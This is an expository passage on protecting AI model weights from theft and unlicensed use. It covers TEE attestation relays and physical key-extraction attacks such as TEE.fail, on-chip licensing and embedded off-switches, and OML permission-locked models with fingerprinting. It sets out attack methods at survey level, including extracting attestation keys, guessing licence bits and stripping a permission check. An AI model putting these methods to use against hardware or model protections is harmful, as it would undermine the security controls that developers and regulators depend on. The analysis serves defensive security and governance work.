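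### Evidence from another machine

In a relay attack, a machine that cannot pass attestation presents evidence from one that can. The hospital's ordinary server might forward the broker's challenge to a genuine TEE elsewhere and return the answer as its own. The nonce does not prevent this, because the evidence is fresh.

A temporary transport key pair lets the ordinary server pass on the decryption key *K* without being able to read it. The broker encrypts *K* with the public key *pk′* in the signed report, and the matching private key *sk′* exists only inside the genuine TEE. If the server replaces *pk′* with a key of its own, the hash in the report no longer matches.

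This protects the model's key from the machine in the middle, but it does not show the broker where the genuine TEE is or who has physical access to it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an attacker who runs the workload on a machine at home and passes it off as one in a guarded data centre. The attacker presents genuine attestation evidence from the home machine, along with a copy of the data centre's public certificate. Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign its processor's unique identifier. The verifier then compares the signed identifier with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about 5 milliseconds to the check. The attacker's evidence fails because it contains a different identifier.

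### Extracted keys and the physical attacks of 2025

The most serious failure is the theft of the key that signs attestation reports. An attacker who has that key can, without running a TEE, sign a report that contains an approved measurement, the current nonce and the attacker's own transport key. The signature is valid, so the broker sends *K*, which the attacker uses to decrypt the weights. Help Net Security points out that nobody can tell from a valid signature whether the signing key is still inside the hardware or has been extracted.

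Three attacks published in autumn 2025 made this a practical concern. All of them require physical access, because the attacker has to attach a device to the connection between the processor and its memory:

- Battering RAM used hardware that its inventors built for about $50 to get at data protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory.
- WireTap extracted an attestation key from an SGX server, also with DDR4.
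- TEE.fail extended such attacks to newer servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail extracted the complete key used to certify a machine's attestation on Intel TDX. On AMD SEV-SNP, it got around a feature meant to hide encrypted memory, which made an older class of information leak possible again. The TEE.fail researchers also used stolen Intel keys to undermine attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs without having to break the GPU, because the GPU's protection relies on the CPU's TEE.

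Sakurai traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to the same design choice. Under a given key, current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its threat model. That position is reasonable for a cloud provider with guards and locked server rooms, whose customers mainly want protection from its software and its remote administrators. It is poorly suited to the hospital's basement. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes three parties: the model owner, the data owner, and the provider of the computing service.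 Here the hospital both owns the data and provides the computing service, so the party that the developer wants to restrain controls physical access to the hardware.

Most available countermeasures try to establish who has custody of a machine, and Sakurai notes that some of them predate the attacks. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, an owner signs its machine's identifier, much as in Sakurai's scheme. AMD can certify a different attestation key for a registered cloud provider, so that the attestation report shows which provider's machine produced it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which predates the disclosure of TEE.fail, proposes using a separate security chip to prove that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. AMD has also introduced mitigations for some attacks on memory. A full repair would require redesigning the memory encryption inside the processor,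 and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for that.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that needs only software, not physical access, on Milan, a generation of AMD server processors that went on sale in 2021. The attack extracted the secret from which the chip derives a different attestation key for each firmware version. Anyone who has that secret can therefore produce valid evidence for a patched version that the machine is not running. A developer can leave Milan processors out of the manifest, but may have no warning about the next affected chip.

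The broker can limit the damage by accepting only the processor that the developer knows is in the hospital. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to a particular chip, so the broker would reject a key stolen from another machine. Without this rule, an attacker who had never been near the hospital could buy any approved server, extract its attestation key, and use it to request the model. The hospital's staff, and anyone who can bribe or deceive them, could still attack the hospital's own processor. Certificates of ownership would not prevent this, because they would correctly show that the machine belongs to the hospital. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach machines belonging to the organisation that vouches for those machines.

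For a chest-scan model, the developer may accept that risk. The attack takes skill, and a hospital caught opening its server would face a lawsuit over a model it could have kept renting. These deterrents are much weaker when a state wants a frontier model. One successful extraction would yield plaintext weights, and revoking the chip's certificate afterwards would not retrieve them. The developer of such a model could require the server to be in a guarded data centre run by a third party, and have the broker require that party's certificate as well as the chip's. Under that arrangement, the hospital's scans would have to leave the building, although neither the developer nor the data centre's administrators should be able to read them.

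## Chips that need a licence to compute

A thief who gets plaintext weights out of the hospital's server still needs a processor to run them. Under the chip licensing outlined earlier, that processor would slow down or stop unless it kept receiving valid tokens, which researchers usually call licences.

### The crypto drip

Tegmark and Omohundro, who proposed processors that run only proven code, also described a simpler check. An AI chip would need a "crypto drip", a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, to keep operating. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens expired soon after issue, the regulator could shut down every system that depended on them by issuing no more. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria that need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

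They credit the idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre's *Crypto-fed Computation* (2022), a forum post, sketches three versions, with the warning that this is not his area of expertise:

- The chip has a digital wallet and pays for each batch of computing by sending coins to an address that nobody can spend from. A public ledger then shows how much computing the chip has bought. Aguirre was unsure how to stop an owner from intercepting the payment and faking the confirmation.
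- The chip sends signed requests for more operations to a separate hardware controller, which sends back signed permission or refuses.
- The manufacturer builds a random text and a set of hashes into the chip. Each hash comes from the text combined with a different secret number. To unlock a fixed amount of computing, the owner enters one of those numbers, and the chip hashes it with the text and looks for a match. The chip then erases the matching hash, so the number cannot work twice.

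The version with built-in hashes needs very little circuitry, and reading the hashes out of the chip would not reveal the secret numbers. Hashes for five years of daily keys would take up about 58 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. But the chip could never do more computing than its hashes allowed for, even if its owner was willing to pay for more.

### Offline licensing in firmware

In offline licensing, a closely related proposal, the chip checks a signed licence itself and needs no network connection while running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a scheme into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that limits the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count multiplications, energy, data moved to and from memory, or clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work).

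*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed early design. The design uses firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, so a manufacturer could add it to chips already sold. A licence contains a device ID, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, would use that up in about eight days.

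The chip would work as follows:

1. When it starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and then looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It verifies the regulator's signature, compares the device ID with its own, and rejects an unreasonable allowance, such as a negative one.
3. It compares the licence number with the highest number it has used before. If the new number is higher, it records that number permanently and adds the cycles to its meter.
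4. While it works, it deducts each clock cycle from the meter.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The device ID stops an owner from using one licence on several chips, and the licence number prevents replay, as in the numbered tokens described earlier. Petrie chose clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and because they closely track the time a chip is in use, which is simple to regulate.

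The chip has to store the highest licence number in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because it can be rolled back to an earlier state. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, which are links that a chip can burn out but never repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them left. If it had 100 and burned one for each eight-day licence, it would use them all in a little over two years. Larger licences would make the fuses last longer, but a regulator that wanted to stop the chip would have to wait longer for the chip's allowance to run out.

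Switching the chip off makes this worse, because the meter is not in permanent memory and the chip loses any remaining allowance. An owner who restarts a chip an hour after loading an eight-day licence needs another licence, and the chip burns another fuse.

A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a new nonce each time it starts, which the owner would send to the regulator to sign. The chip would then need no record of past licences, but it could not do any work until it received the regulator's signature.

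In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment about a year. Based on NVIDIA's documentation, the H100, its leading AI chip at the time, appeared to have the main security features already, although Petrie could not tell how much secure memory was free. He thought the work would probably be simpler than building NVIDIA's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because a licence check doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of workload.

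Within weeks of introducing the mining limit, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed it on some cards. Offline licensing has the same weakness, since one flawed but correctly signed firmware release would let owners bypass the check. A chip keeps accepting an old release until someone raises its minimum permitted version, and an owner who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to do that. An employee of the manufacturer could also sign a version without the check.

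An owner could also attack the chip without changing the firmware, by interfering with the wires that carry the clock signal so that the meter runs slow, or by disabling the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie proposes that the chip compare several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. He accepts that firmware on existing hardware cannot resist every physical attack, and aims to make such attacks too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

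### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker who defeats the single check in the firmware design has unlocked the whole chip. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that sends data left or right, and works independently of the others:

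1. At power-on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce from the electrical noise in a small circuit.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the issuer, which signs a licence for each one.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into its circuitry, then increases its allowance.
5. It deducts one for every operation it permits. At zero, it blocks the logic it controls, and the chip's results become useless.

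This design needs no scarce permanent memory. The nonce prevents replay, and an owner cannot restore an old allowance by restarting the chip, because every restart sets the allowance to zero. However, the chip needs a new set of licences after every restart, including one caused by a power cut.

The blocks would take up very little space. Petrie bases his estimate on a published circuit that handles ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme, with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is fewer than 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 to cover the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

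Petrie's estimate of the risk of a repeated nonce contains a harmless error. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences a day and five years, and gets about 36 trillion past licences, but the product is 3.65 trillion. His total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number he uses elsewhere, so the error may be in that factor. The chance that a new nonce matches a past one is about 10⁻²⁵ with 36.5 trillion past licences, and a tenth of that with 3.65 trillion. Even at the higher figure, an attacker who could make a block produce a million nonces a second would wait about 300 billion years for a match.

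The nonces cause a different problem for a data centre that limits outgoing data. Petrie estimates their total size at about 10 kilobytes, enough for several hundred blocks. Ten thousand blocks would produce 160 kilobytes per chip at each renewal. With two renewals a day, a site with 100,000 chips would send out 32 gigabytes a day, more than three times the daily limit in the earlier example of slowing a theft. Nonces and encrypted weights both look like random data, so an insider could try to hide a stolen model in this traffic.

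The large number of blocks defends against physical attack. Someone might make one circuit skip a check by disturbing its voltage or hitting it with a laser, but they would have to do this to thousands of circuits, and Petrie would have the circuits run their checks at random times. A focused ion beam can edit a chip's wiring, but most of these tools cannot resolve the finest features of modern AI chips. Petrie would also place the security transistors beside the logic they control, so that a clumsy edit would break the chip. To prevent an owner from finding a route through the chip that avoids the blocks, he would audit the layout to ensure that every path passes through several of them.

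Extra copies of a block don't help if someone breaks the signature scheme, because the same method of forging licences would unlock them all. ECDSA belongs to the family that the NSA's December warning may have put in doubt. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that resist attacks by quantum computers. An attacker would then have to defeat every kind, since any block without a valid licence spoils the computation.

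### A lock without cryptography

One of Petrie's alternative blocks uses no cryptographic algorithm. In a trusted facility, the manufacturer writes 10,000 secret random bits into the block and gives the issuer a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 positions in the secret, and the licence is the 50 bits at those positions.

Every licence reveals some of the secret to the owner. Petrie assumes roughly one licence a month, plus extra ones for restarts, or about 100 over five years. At worst, these reveal 5,000 bits, half the secret. For a typical new nonce, the owner would then know 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which have 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible combinations. If the block accepts one guess a second, trying them all takes 388 days.

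That estimate assumes that the attacker has to answer whichever nonce the block issues. If the block issued a new nonce every second on request, the attacker could wait for an easy one. About one nonce in 2,000 would leave no more than 13 unknown bits, so one should appear in roughly 35 minutes, and 2¹³ guesses take less than two and a half hours. The block would therefore have to limit how often it replaced an unanswered nonce, as well as how fast it accepted guesses. With such a limit, it could usefully supplement the other blocks, as Petrie intends.

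He describes two further alternatives. To avoid relying on its random-number circuit, a block could build each nonce from its own ID and a licence counter, which would use about 2,000 one-way bits for five years of daily licences. To avoid relying on public-key cryptography, a block could share a secret key with the issuer, but this carries the same risk of forgery as any symmetric scheme.

### Slowing a chip down

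*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which a chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence runs out, rather than stop completely. The operator could still save work and keep basic functions running.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) tested finer controls on a simulated A100. Most of these restrict the L2 cache, a store of fast memory that the whole chip shares. Which control works best depends on whether a language model is reading a prompt or writing an answer. Reducing the cache to an eighth of its size cut performance by 80 per cent during reading but by only 3 per cent during writing. Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut performance by 3 per cent during reading and 80 per cent during writing. A chip would need both controls to slow down both stages.

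Each control would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, and performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles. That is less than a tenth of a millisecond at the A100's clock speed. Ma and Forzani give 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake. They tested the controls in a simulator and assumed that nobody can alter the chip.

A mild slowdown would do little to stop the use of stolen weights, because a thief whose chips ran at one-fifth of normal speed could get the same output by using five times as many. A slowdown to 1 per cent of normal speed would seriously hinder anyone serving many users, but someone who wanted only a few answers a day could tolerate it.

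### What a licensed chip does for stolen weights

Unlike encryption, chip licensing can hinder a thief who already has a decrypted model. A group that wanted to serve a stolen frontier model to millions of people might need tens of thousands of chips. If all those chips needed licences, the issuer would see the requests and could ask who was making them.

But the licence in either of Petrie's designs covers a chip and an amount of work, not a model. If the hospital has a licensed chip for reading chest scans, one of its engineers could load a stolen model onto it overnight, and the meter would only count the cycles. A thief could also rent time on someone else's licensed chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies already rent computing power from overseas data centres instead of buying restricted chips.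 The licence issuer would deal with the data centre's owner and might know nothing about the customer.

Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only specific model weights. The chip would then have to identify the model, but a block that only routes data has access to too little of it to do so. A list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, since changing one weight changes the hash, so the chip would need a list of permitted models instead. The issuer would have to approve every fine-tuned or quantised version before anyone could run it. The scheme is meant to burden lawful owners as little as possible, so this would be a large change.

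### Existing stock and foreign chips

Aguirre himself raised the most obvious objection, that people who don't want outside control can use chips without locks. Petrie's firmware design partly answers this, because it could be installed on chips that are already in use. Governments could require the update or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work on a large cloud company, but not on a smuggler, who has no warranty to protect and would not install the update.

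Another reply is that old chips soon provide only a small share of total computing power. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of the world's NVIDIA chips doubles every 10 months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock from some date on, unlocked chips would provide less than 4 per cent of the total four years later, even if none had worn out.

That would make it hard to assemble enough unlocked chips to train a frontier model, the activity most of these proposals aim to control. It would do much less to stop somebody from running stolen weights. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example fits in the memory of one H100 when quantised to 4 bits, so even a small stock of unlocked chips could run many copies.

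New chips without locks could also come from countries outside the scheme. Ansari notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the manufacture of advanced chips as of 2023, which gives the governments that oversee them some leverage. He expects this leverage to decline, and he cites an estimate that the locks would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Counting from April 2026, when his paper appeared, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034. A lock under foreign control also gives other countries a reason to make their own chips.

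Countries might accept locked chips in exchange for access to more of them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable controls might spare some countries from wider export restrictions, but they add that governments would probably need extremely high confidence in the controls before lifting any existing restrictions. Petrie thinks manufacturers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers they would otherwise have to refuse.

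### Physical tampering

The owner of a licensed chip has physical access to it and may want to break its lock, like the hospital with its own TEE. Petrie judges the embedded design by whether it prevents the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main attacker he considers is a secret project with a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise, and he treats an openly hostile state as a more ambitious test.

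Petrie's measure is a sensible standard for stopping large training runs, because an attack that takes a specialist a month per chip is of little use to someone who needs 10,000 working chips. But the same attack could be enough for someone with stolen weights who needs only one or eight, so locks that meet the standard could still fail to keep a stolen model from running.

Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective shell. Another design puts the check in one separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to shield. But the enclosure becomes a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip. A third approach adapts the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already have. It would be the cheapest, but Ansari rates it the weakest against a determined owner, because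 firmware can reach those counters, which engineers designed for finding faults.

He argues that locks should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, since no hardware can resist every attack. Inspectors would then have to find and examine the chips, so this approach suits declared data centres much better than smuggled hardware. In declared data centres there are also simpler ways to enforce a pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes unplugging the chips and checking this through cameras, inspections or the site's power use. It warns that operating licences which resist adversaries may be difficult to design. Such licences would be most useful for chips whose location the issuer doesn't know. An owner could shield such a chip from any "off" signal, so Petrie makes it stop by default when permission doesn't arrive.

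### Who could switch the chips off

A regulator that can disable a smuggler's chips by withholding licences can also disable a hospital's. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to give a foreign government such power over their computing. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want regulators to have this power as part of an international "pause button" for training runs above a certain size, but they too acknowledge that the political will may be lacking.

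The usual reply is to require several signatures, which still leaves open who should have the power to issue licences. Petrie suggests a quorum of independent parties, and Ansari discusses proposals that would require approval from all of a group of governments, or from a majority. Choosing between unanimity and a majority is difficult because the chips stop without approval. If every government has to sign, any one of them can halt everybody's chips by doing nothing, but if a majority is enough, that majority can switch off the chips of a country it dislikes.

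Petrie would let chip manufacturers distribute licences but not decide who gets them, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. He also notes that a design flaw in the blocks could shut down chips with valid licences. A well-meaning issuer's mistake could disrupt the hospital as much as a hostile decision.

### Prototypes, products and laws

Some commercial processors already need a licence for certain functions. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers the licences that unlock them. This shows that a manufacturer can sell hardware with locked features, but it is much weaker evidence that a lock could withstand a state, or an owner who stood to lose the use of the whole chip.

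Nobody appears to have built either of Petrie's designs. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware controls, published in April 2026, puts on-chip metering and embedded off-switches in the category "requires R&D", which means the technology is plausible but has no working prototypes. In July, Ma and Forzani wrote that hardware enforcement still consisted largely of policy proposals.

Location tracking is further along. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips. According to The Standard, NVIDIA announced days before a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

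The American bill closest to becoming law also concerns location. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that one has reached a prohibited user. It passed a committee vote in March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed (Business Times, *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*). An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would allow up to a year after enactment for the final rules.

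The Act would not switch off a smuggled chip. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, was planning a bill that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that he now intends to introduce a separate, stricter proposal in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before operating.

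## Models built to work only with permission

A licensed chip measures the amount of computing, not the number of scans, and a thief can avoid it by running the model on older hardware. A check built into the weights would be present in every copy of the model, whatever chip it ran on. But the hospital can read and edit the weights on its own computer, so it can also read and edit the check.

### A signature for every input

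The most developed proposal of this kind is OML ("open-access, monetizable and loyal"). "Loyal" means the model works only if its owner has approved the use beforehand. Cheng, Contente and colleagues first presented the idea in *OML* (2024), a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that works on AI and cryptocurrency, and revised the paper in 2025.

The owner turns an ordinary model *M* into a locked version *L*, which takes an input *x* and a permission *p*. For the hospital, one use would go as follows:

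1. The hospital computes *h*(*x*), a short commitment to the scan *x*, such as a hash, and sends it to the developer.
2. The developer checks that the hospital has scans left, deducts one, and returns *p*ₓ = *σ*(*h*(*x*), *k*), where *σ* is a signing function and *k* is the developer's secret key.
3. The hospital runs *L*(*x*, *p*ₓ) on its own machine and gets the report.

Cheng and colleagues set three conditions, the first two of which use a measure *d* of how far apart two answers are. With the right permission, *d*(*L*(*x*, *p*ₓ), *M*(*x*)) must be at most a small number *ε*₁, so that paying customers get nearly the same answers as *M* would give. With any invalid permission, the distance must exceed a larger number *ε*₂. Running *L* may take at most 1 + *ε*₃ times as long as running *M*.

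This permission is a token bound to an input. If the hospital presents it again with the same scan, it gets a report it already has, or a rewording of that report if the model generates text partly at random. The permission fails with a different scan. The model therefore doesn't need to store a record of past uses, and the developer can keep the count on its own server.

In return, the hospital has to contact the developer about every scan. It could request permissions for a batch and then disconnect, but only for scans it has already taken. The scans stay in the building. A hash hides a chest scan well, but a developer could identify a short text prompt by hashing likely prompts and looking for a match.

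### Extraction and forgery

Two games define security for such a model. In both, the attacker has all of *L*, can inspect and change any part of it, and can obtain permissions for up to *N* inputs.

In the extraction game, the attacker tries to build a separate model that needs no permission. The referee then draws a new input, and the attacker wins if the separate model's answer is within *ε*₁ of *M*'s. In the forgery game, the attacker sees a new input and tries to produce a permission for it. The attacker wins with any string that makes *L*'s answer fall within *ε*₁ of *M*'s, even if the string isn't a genuine signature. A scheme resists an attack if no attacker with a given amount of computing time and *N* permissions can win that game with more than a small, stated probability.

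An attacker can often win the extraction game against some simple models by guessing. Suppose a model answers only "tumour" or "no tumour", and 95 per cent of its answers are "no tumour". A program that always prints "no tumour" would win the game 95 per cent of the time without copying anything. For such a model, the developer would have to compare the attacker's success with what guessing could achieve.

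The obvious design, a wrapper that verifies the signature on *h*(*x*) and then runs *M*, loses the extraction game even if nobody can forge a signature. The attacker can delete the instruction that chooses between running *M* and returning an error, which leaves just *M*, or force the result of the check to "yes" while the program runs. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check "entangled" with the model's own calculations, so that removing it would ruin the model.

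### What the three theorems establish

The first theorem shows that perfect security is impossible against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the attacker can use permissions to get the model's answer to each one and store the answers in a table that replaces the model. If there are infinitely many, the attacker can fit a new model to more and more answers until its average error approaches zero. No real customer could do either, but the theorem still implies that any protection has to depend on limits to the attacker's computing power or permissions.

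The second theorem uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled. The developer would write a program that runs *M* when the signature is valid and returns noise otherwise, then scramble it and publish the result. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this resists both attacks if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for programs of the model's kind and nobody can forge the signatures.

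Their argument about forgery is that scrambling doesn't change a program's outputs, so an attacker who gets a good answer for a new scan must have found a valid signature for it.

Cheng and colleagues' argument about extraction has a gap. They imagine a second program that computes the same function but mixes the check more deeply into the model. A method for removing the check from the first scrambled program would also have to work on the scrambled second one, because otherwise it would tell the two apart, which the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation rules out. But they assume, without proving it, that the method would fail on the second program. A very simple model could also be reconstructed from a few answers, however well the developer had scrambled it. The theorem is a long way from practical use because this kind of obfuscation is far too slow for large models.

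The third theorem concerns how many answers an attacker needs. Suppose *M* belongs to a class of functions with pseudo-dimension *D*, which measures how many different patterns the class can fit. The attacker obtains answers to *N* random inputs and picks the function in the class that fits them best. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its average squared error is at most *ε* if

*N* ≥ *C* · (*D* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

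where *C* is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of answers.

A developer who wants to prevent this kind of copying must issue fewer permissions than the formula gives. But staying below that number does not guarantee protection, because the theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for learning, and an attacker may need far fewer. The attacker might start from a similar public model or choose especially informative inputs. (The theorem also ignores computing time, so an attacker with enough answers might still be unable to find the best-fitting function.)

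An experiment in *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) suggests how large the difference can be. The researchers used only the answers of an unprotected image classifier, which had about 11 million weights, to train copies of it. A copy trained on 1,000 answers was 43 per cent accurate and one trained on 50,000 was 85 per cent accurate, compared with 92.5 per cent for the original. If *D* is about the number of weights and *ε* is 0.1, the formula gives 1.1 billion answers, multiplied by *C*. The comparison is rough because accuracy and squared error are different measures, but someone could make a usable copy even if the developer kept the number of answers far below the theorem's limit.

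### Four ways to build it

Ordinary software obfuscation makes a program hard to read but lacks the mathematical guarantee of theoretical obfuscation. One example in *OML* changes ReLU, an operation inside many networks that turns negative numbers into zero by computing max(*x*, 0). The altered version computes max(*x*, 1 − *v*), where *v* is 1 if the permission is valid and 0 otherwise. With a valid permission, this is the usual ReLU. Without one, every value below 1 becomes 1, and the errors spread through the rest of the network.

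But *v* is a single bit, and an attacker who finds it can set it to 1 everywhere. The developer can hide the bit by renaming parts of the model, adding useless layers and scrambling the order of the code. These changes slow the model only slightly and will deter a casual customer, but Cheng and colleagues concede that a dedicated team of reverse engineers will eventually break the protection.

Running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the customer from editing the check. Cheng and colleagues considered this impractical for large models because TEEs for GPUs were not yet commercially available. NVIDIA has since started selling confidential GPUs, but the customer's physical access to the hardware remains a problem.

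Fully homomorphic encryption can hide the plaintext weights from the customer without relying on trusted hardware. The developer publishes encrypted weights. A hospital encrypts its scan with the developer's public key, runs the model on the encrypted data and gets an encrypted report. Only the developer can decrypt the report, and it does so if the hospital has a valid permission. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so an analysis that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

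The developer would also see every report. Before decrypting anything, the developer would need proof that the hospital had run the model on the scan named in the permission. *OML* makes this proof optional, but without it the hospital could submit one of the encrypted weights in place of a report and have the developer decrypt it.

Fingerprinting gives up on refusing and looks for unreported use afterwards.

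| Method | What stops unpermitted use | Cost in speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | A check hidden in the program | Very small | A skilled attacker can find and remove the check |
| TEE | Hardware that the customer cannot easily open or alter | A few per cent on current GPUs | Physical attacks, and reliance on the manufacturer |
| Homomorphic encryption | Only the developer can decrypt the answer | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | Too slow for large models |
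| Fingerprinting | Nothing; the developer penalises it later | Almost none | Private use, and customers who hide the fingerprints |

Cheng and colleagues also describe a mixture called Melange, in which the developer puts a few layers in a TEE or encrypts them, and obfuscates the rest. An attacker would then have to buy enough answers to train replacements for the protected layers. They claim that this cost has a provable minimum, which the developer can set through the price per query. Their third theorem doesn't prove such a minimum, because it gives the number of answers that is sufficient, not the number that is necessary.

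### Catching unreported use

The version that Cheng and colleagues tested, OML 1.0, uses fingerprinting. The customer receives weights that work without any permission and signs a licence that requires a permission for every use. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, describe the protocol for a company, called the host, that offers the model to the public:

1. The developer trains the model to give particular answers to certain secret questions. Each pair of question and answer is a fingerprint.
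2. The host signs the licence, puts up a deposit and receives the weights.
3. For every question from a user, the host asks Sentient's platform for a signed permission, and the platform charges for it.
4. Investigators called provers pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions.
5. If the host gives the fingerprint answer and the platform has no record of a permission for that question, the host has used the model without reporting it and loses money from the deposit.

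The signed permission here serves as a record that protects an honest host from a false accusation, but the model runs just as well without it.

If a host fails to report a share *α* of its queries, and provers ask *n* independent secret questions, its chance of escaping detection is (1 − *α*)ⁿ. With 10 per cent of queries unreported and 50 questions, this is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. With 1,024 questions, a host that left more than 1.4 per cent of its queries unreported would have less than one chance in a million of escaping. An appendix to *OML* uses *α* for the reported share instead, and mistakenly gives 1 − *α*ⁿ, the chance of catching the host, as the chance of escape.

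The formula assumes that the host skips reports at random. A host could instead report every query from strangers and hide only those from customers it knows, so a prover posing as a new user would never find an unreported query. If a hospital uses the model only for its own patients, provers cannot query it at all. Cheng (2025), in slides also titled *OML*, lists weaknesses of OML 1.0 that include undetected private use and the inability to withdraw access once a host has the weights.

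Detection comes only after the misuse has happened. A deposit can compensate a developer for unpaid scans, but Cheng argues that money is no remedy where a single harmful answer would be unacceptable.

### How many fingerprints a model can hold

Provers can use each fingerprint only once, because the test reveals the question to the host, which can then block it. At 50 questions per investigation, 1,024 fingerprints would last about 20 investigations.

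Training a model to answer questions made of random text fragments does little damage to its other abilities, but the host can easily recognise such questions. Natural-looking questions are harder to spot, but teaching the model arbitrary answers to them makes it worse at ordinary tasks. Cheng and colleagues reduced this damage by repeatedly averaging the weights with those of the original model during training. This let them put up to 1,024 fingerprints into Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights, with little loss of quality.

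They also tested what happens when a host fine-tunes the model for its own purposes, using a standard set of about 50,000 instructions:

| Fingerprints inserted | Fingerprints surviving | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Standing instructions that a host adds to every question can also change the answers. In one test with such instructions, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral gave the right fingerprint answer only 47 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 98 per cent when the developer included similar instructions while inserting the fingerprints.

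*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that fits many more fingerprints into a model. It starts with a natural question and ranks the possible next fragments of text by probability. It skips the most likely fragments, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and chooses at random from the next three. The answer is unusual but still sensible, so the model changes less in learning it. Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, with little loss of quality. Oh and colleagues report that about 4,000 fingerprints of this kind survived fine-tuning, compared with fewer than 100 of those made by pairing English phrases at random.

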